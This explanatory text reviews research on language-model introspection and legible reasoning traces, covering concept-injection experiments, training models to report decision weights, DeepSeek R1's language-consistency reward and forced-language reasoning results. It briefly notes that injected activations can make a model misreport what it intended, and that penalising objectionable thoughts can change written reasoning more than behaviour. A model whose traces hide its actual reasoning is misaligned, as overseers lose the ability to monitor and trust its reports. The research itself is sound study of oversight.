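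Models can describe some things about themselves accurately. Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by putting a known "thought" into a model and asking whether it noticed it. To represent capital letters, for example, the researchers took the model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on the same text in ordinary case. They added the difference to the model's activations during a later conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought, which seemed related to loudness or shouting.

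Claude said this before the pattern had affected any text it could have read back, so it wasn't simply inferring this from its own words. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, none of Anthropic's standard models reported one. The researchers could verify only that the model had detected a concept and named it correctly. The model may have made up other details, such as that the thought stood out unnaturally.

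In an experiment similar to the one with the swapped photographs, researchers made Claude's reply begin with an out-of-place word, "bread". When they asked about the word, Claude called it an accident. But when they injected the pattern for bread into its activations before that point, Claude accepted the word as intended. It had apparently checked its earlier "thinking", which most people in the photograph experiment failed to do. However, this also means that anyone who can change a model's activations can change what it claims to have chosen.

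Models can also report how much weight they give different factors when they choose. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from Betley and colleagues, who had trained models to have tendencies such as risk-seeking and found that the models could report them. Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who is looking for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five attributes of the options. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked it for the weights in separate conversations so that it couldn't look back at those choices.

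| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, which had not seen the choices | .10 | −.01 |
| After training on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other characters | .74 | .75 |
| Weights the models already had for new characters, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| The same, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

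The first row shows that the models could not have guessed these weights from common sense. In the last two rows, training on some reports improved other reports, about preferences that the researchers had not instilled. The best correlations are close to the .80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, but with a correlation of .75, the report of any single weight can still be well off.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on a character's choices may also have taught the models to describe the character correctly, without inspecting how they chose. The researchers also asked only for weights, which even people report better than the method they used to combine them. This may partly explain why the results look so different from those for addition, where the question was about the method.

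In process supervision, a marker rewards a readable step without knowing what the model computed. Plunkett and colleagues had a good idea of the weights the models used in their decisions, so they could train the models on correct reports. This is closer to training for faithfulness, but it works only where researchers can independently establish what the model computed. Penalising a model for objectionable thoughts, by contrast, can change its written reasoning more than its behaviour.

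### What readable traces cost

DeepSeek put a direct price on legibility when it trained R1 to keep to one language. It added this reward for each trace:

language reward = words in the target language / all words.

An English trace of 1,000 words that includes 50 in Chinese would get a reward of 0.95. DeepSeek tested the reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward, but its traces stayed consistent in language with it. Performance with the reward was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. *DeepSeek-R1* accepts that loss because people prefer to read the consistent traces.

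DeepSeek was more cautious about letting other rewards shape the reasoning. When it rewarded R1 for helpfulness, it judged only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. For safety, it judged both the reasoning and the summary.

Performance can drop much more when users want a model to think in their own language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on questions in 11 languages. The models often ignored instructions about which language to think in and switched to English or Chinese. To prevent this, the researchers started the model's thinking with a sentence in the requested language saying that it would think in that language. The table gives results for two models with 32 billion parameters, one of which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's traces.

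| Instruction only → first sentence supplied | Thinking in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model, competition mathematics | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| DeepSeek model, advanced science | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| DeepSeek model, school mathematics | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, competition mathematics | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
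| Skywork-OR1, advanced science | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1, school mathematics | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

These losses are evidence that the models were using the reasoning they wrote, since writing an unused trace in Thai instead of English should not affect the answer. The evidence is indirect, though, because supplying an unusual first sentence might also have disrupted the models in other ways.

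The losses were smaller in school mathematics because the models already used the requested language for most of those problems, so far fewer traces changed. For every 100 traces that switched language, Skywork-OR1 lost about 24 correct answers in competition mathematics, 22 in science and 23 in school mathematics. By that rough measure, it relied on its traces about as much for easy problems as for hard ones.

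The loss also depends on the reader's language. The models were generally most accurate when they thought in English, even if the question was in another language, so an English speaker could read the trace without losing accuracy. A Thai speaker had to choose between a trace they could check and an answer more likely to be right. To reduce this problem, Qi and colleagues gave a smaller model extra training in Japanese, Thai and Telugu, with as few as 100 examples per language. It then kept to the requested language more often, but its answers were still less accurate.
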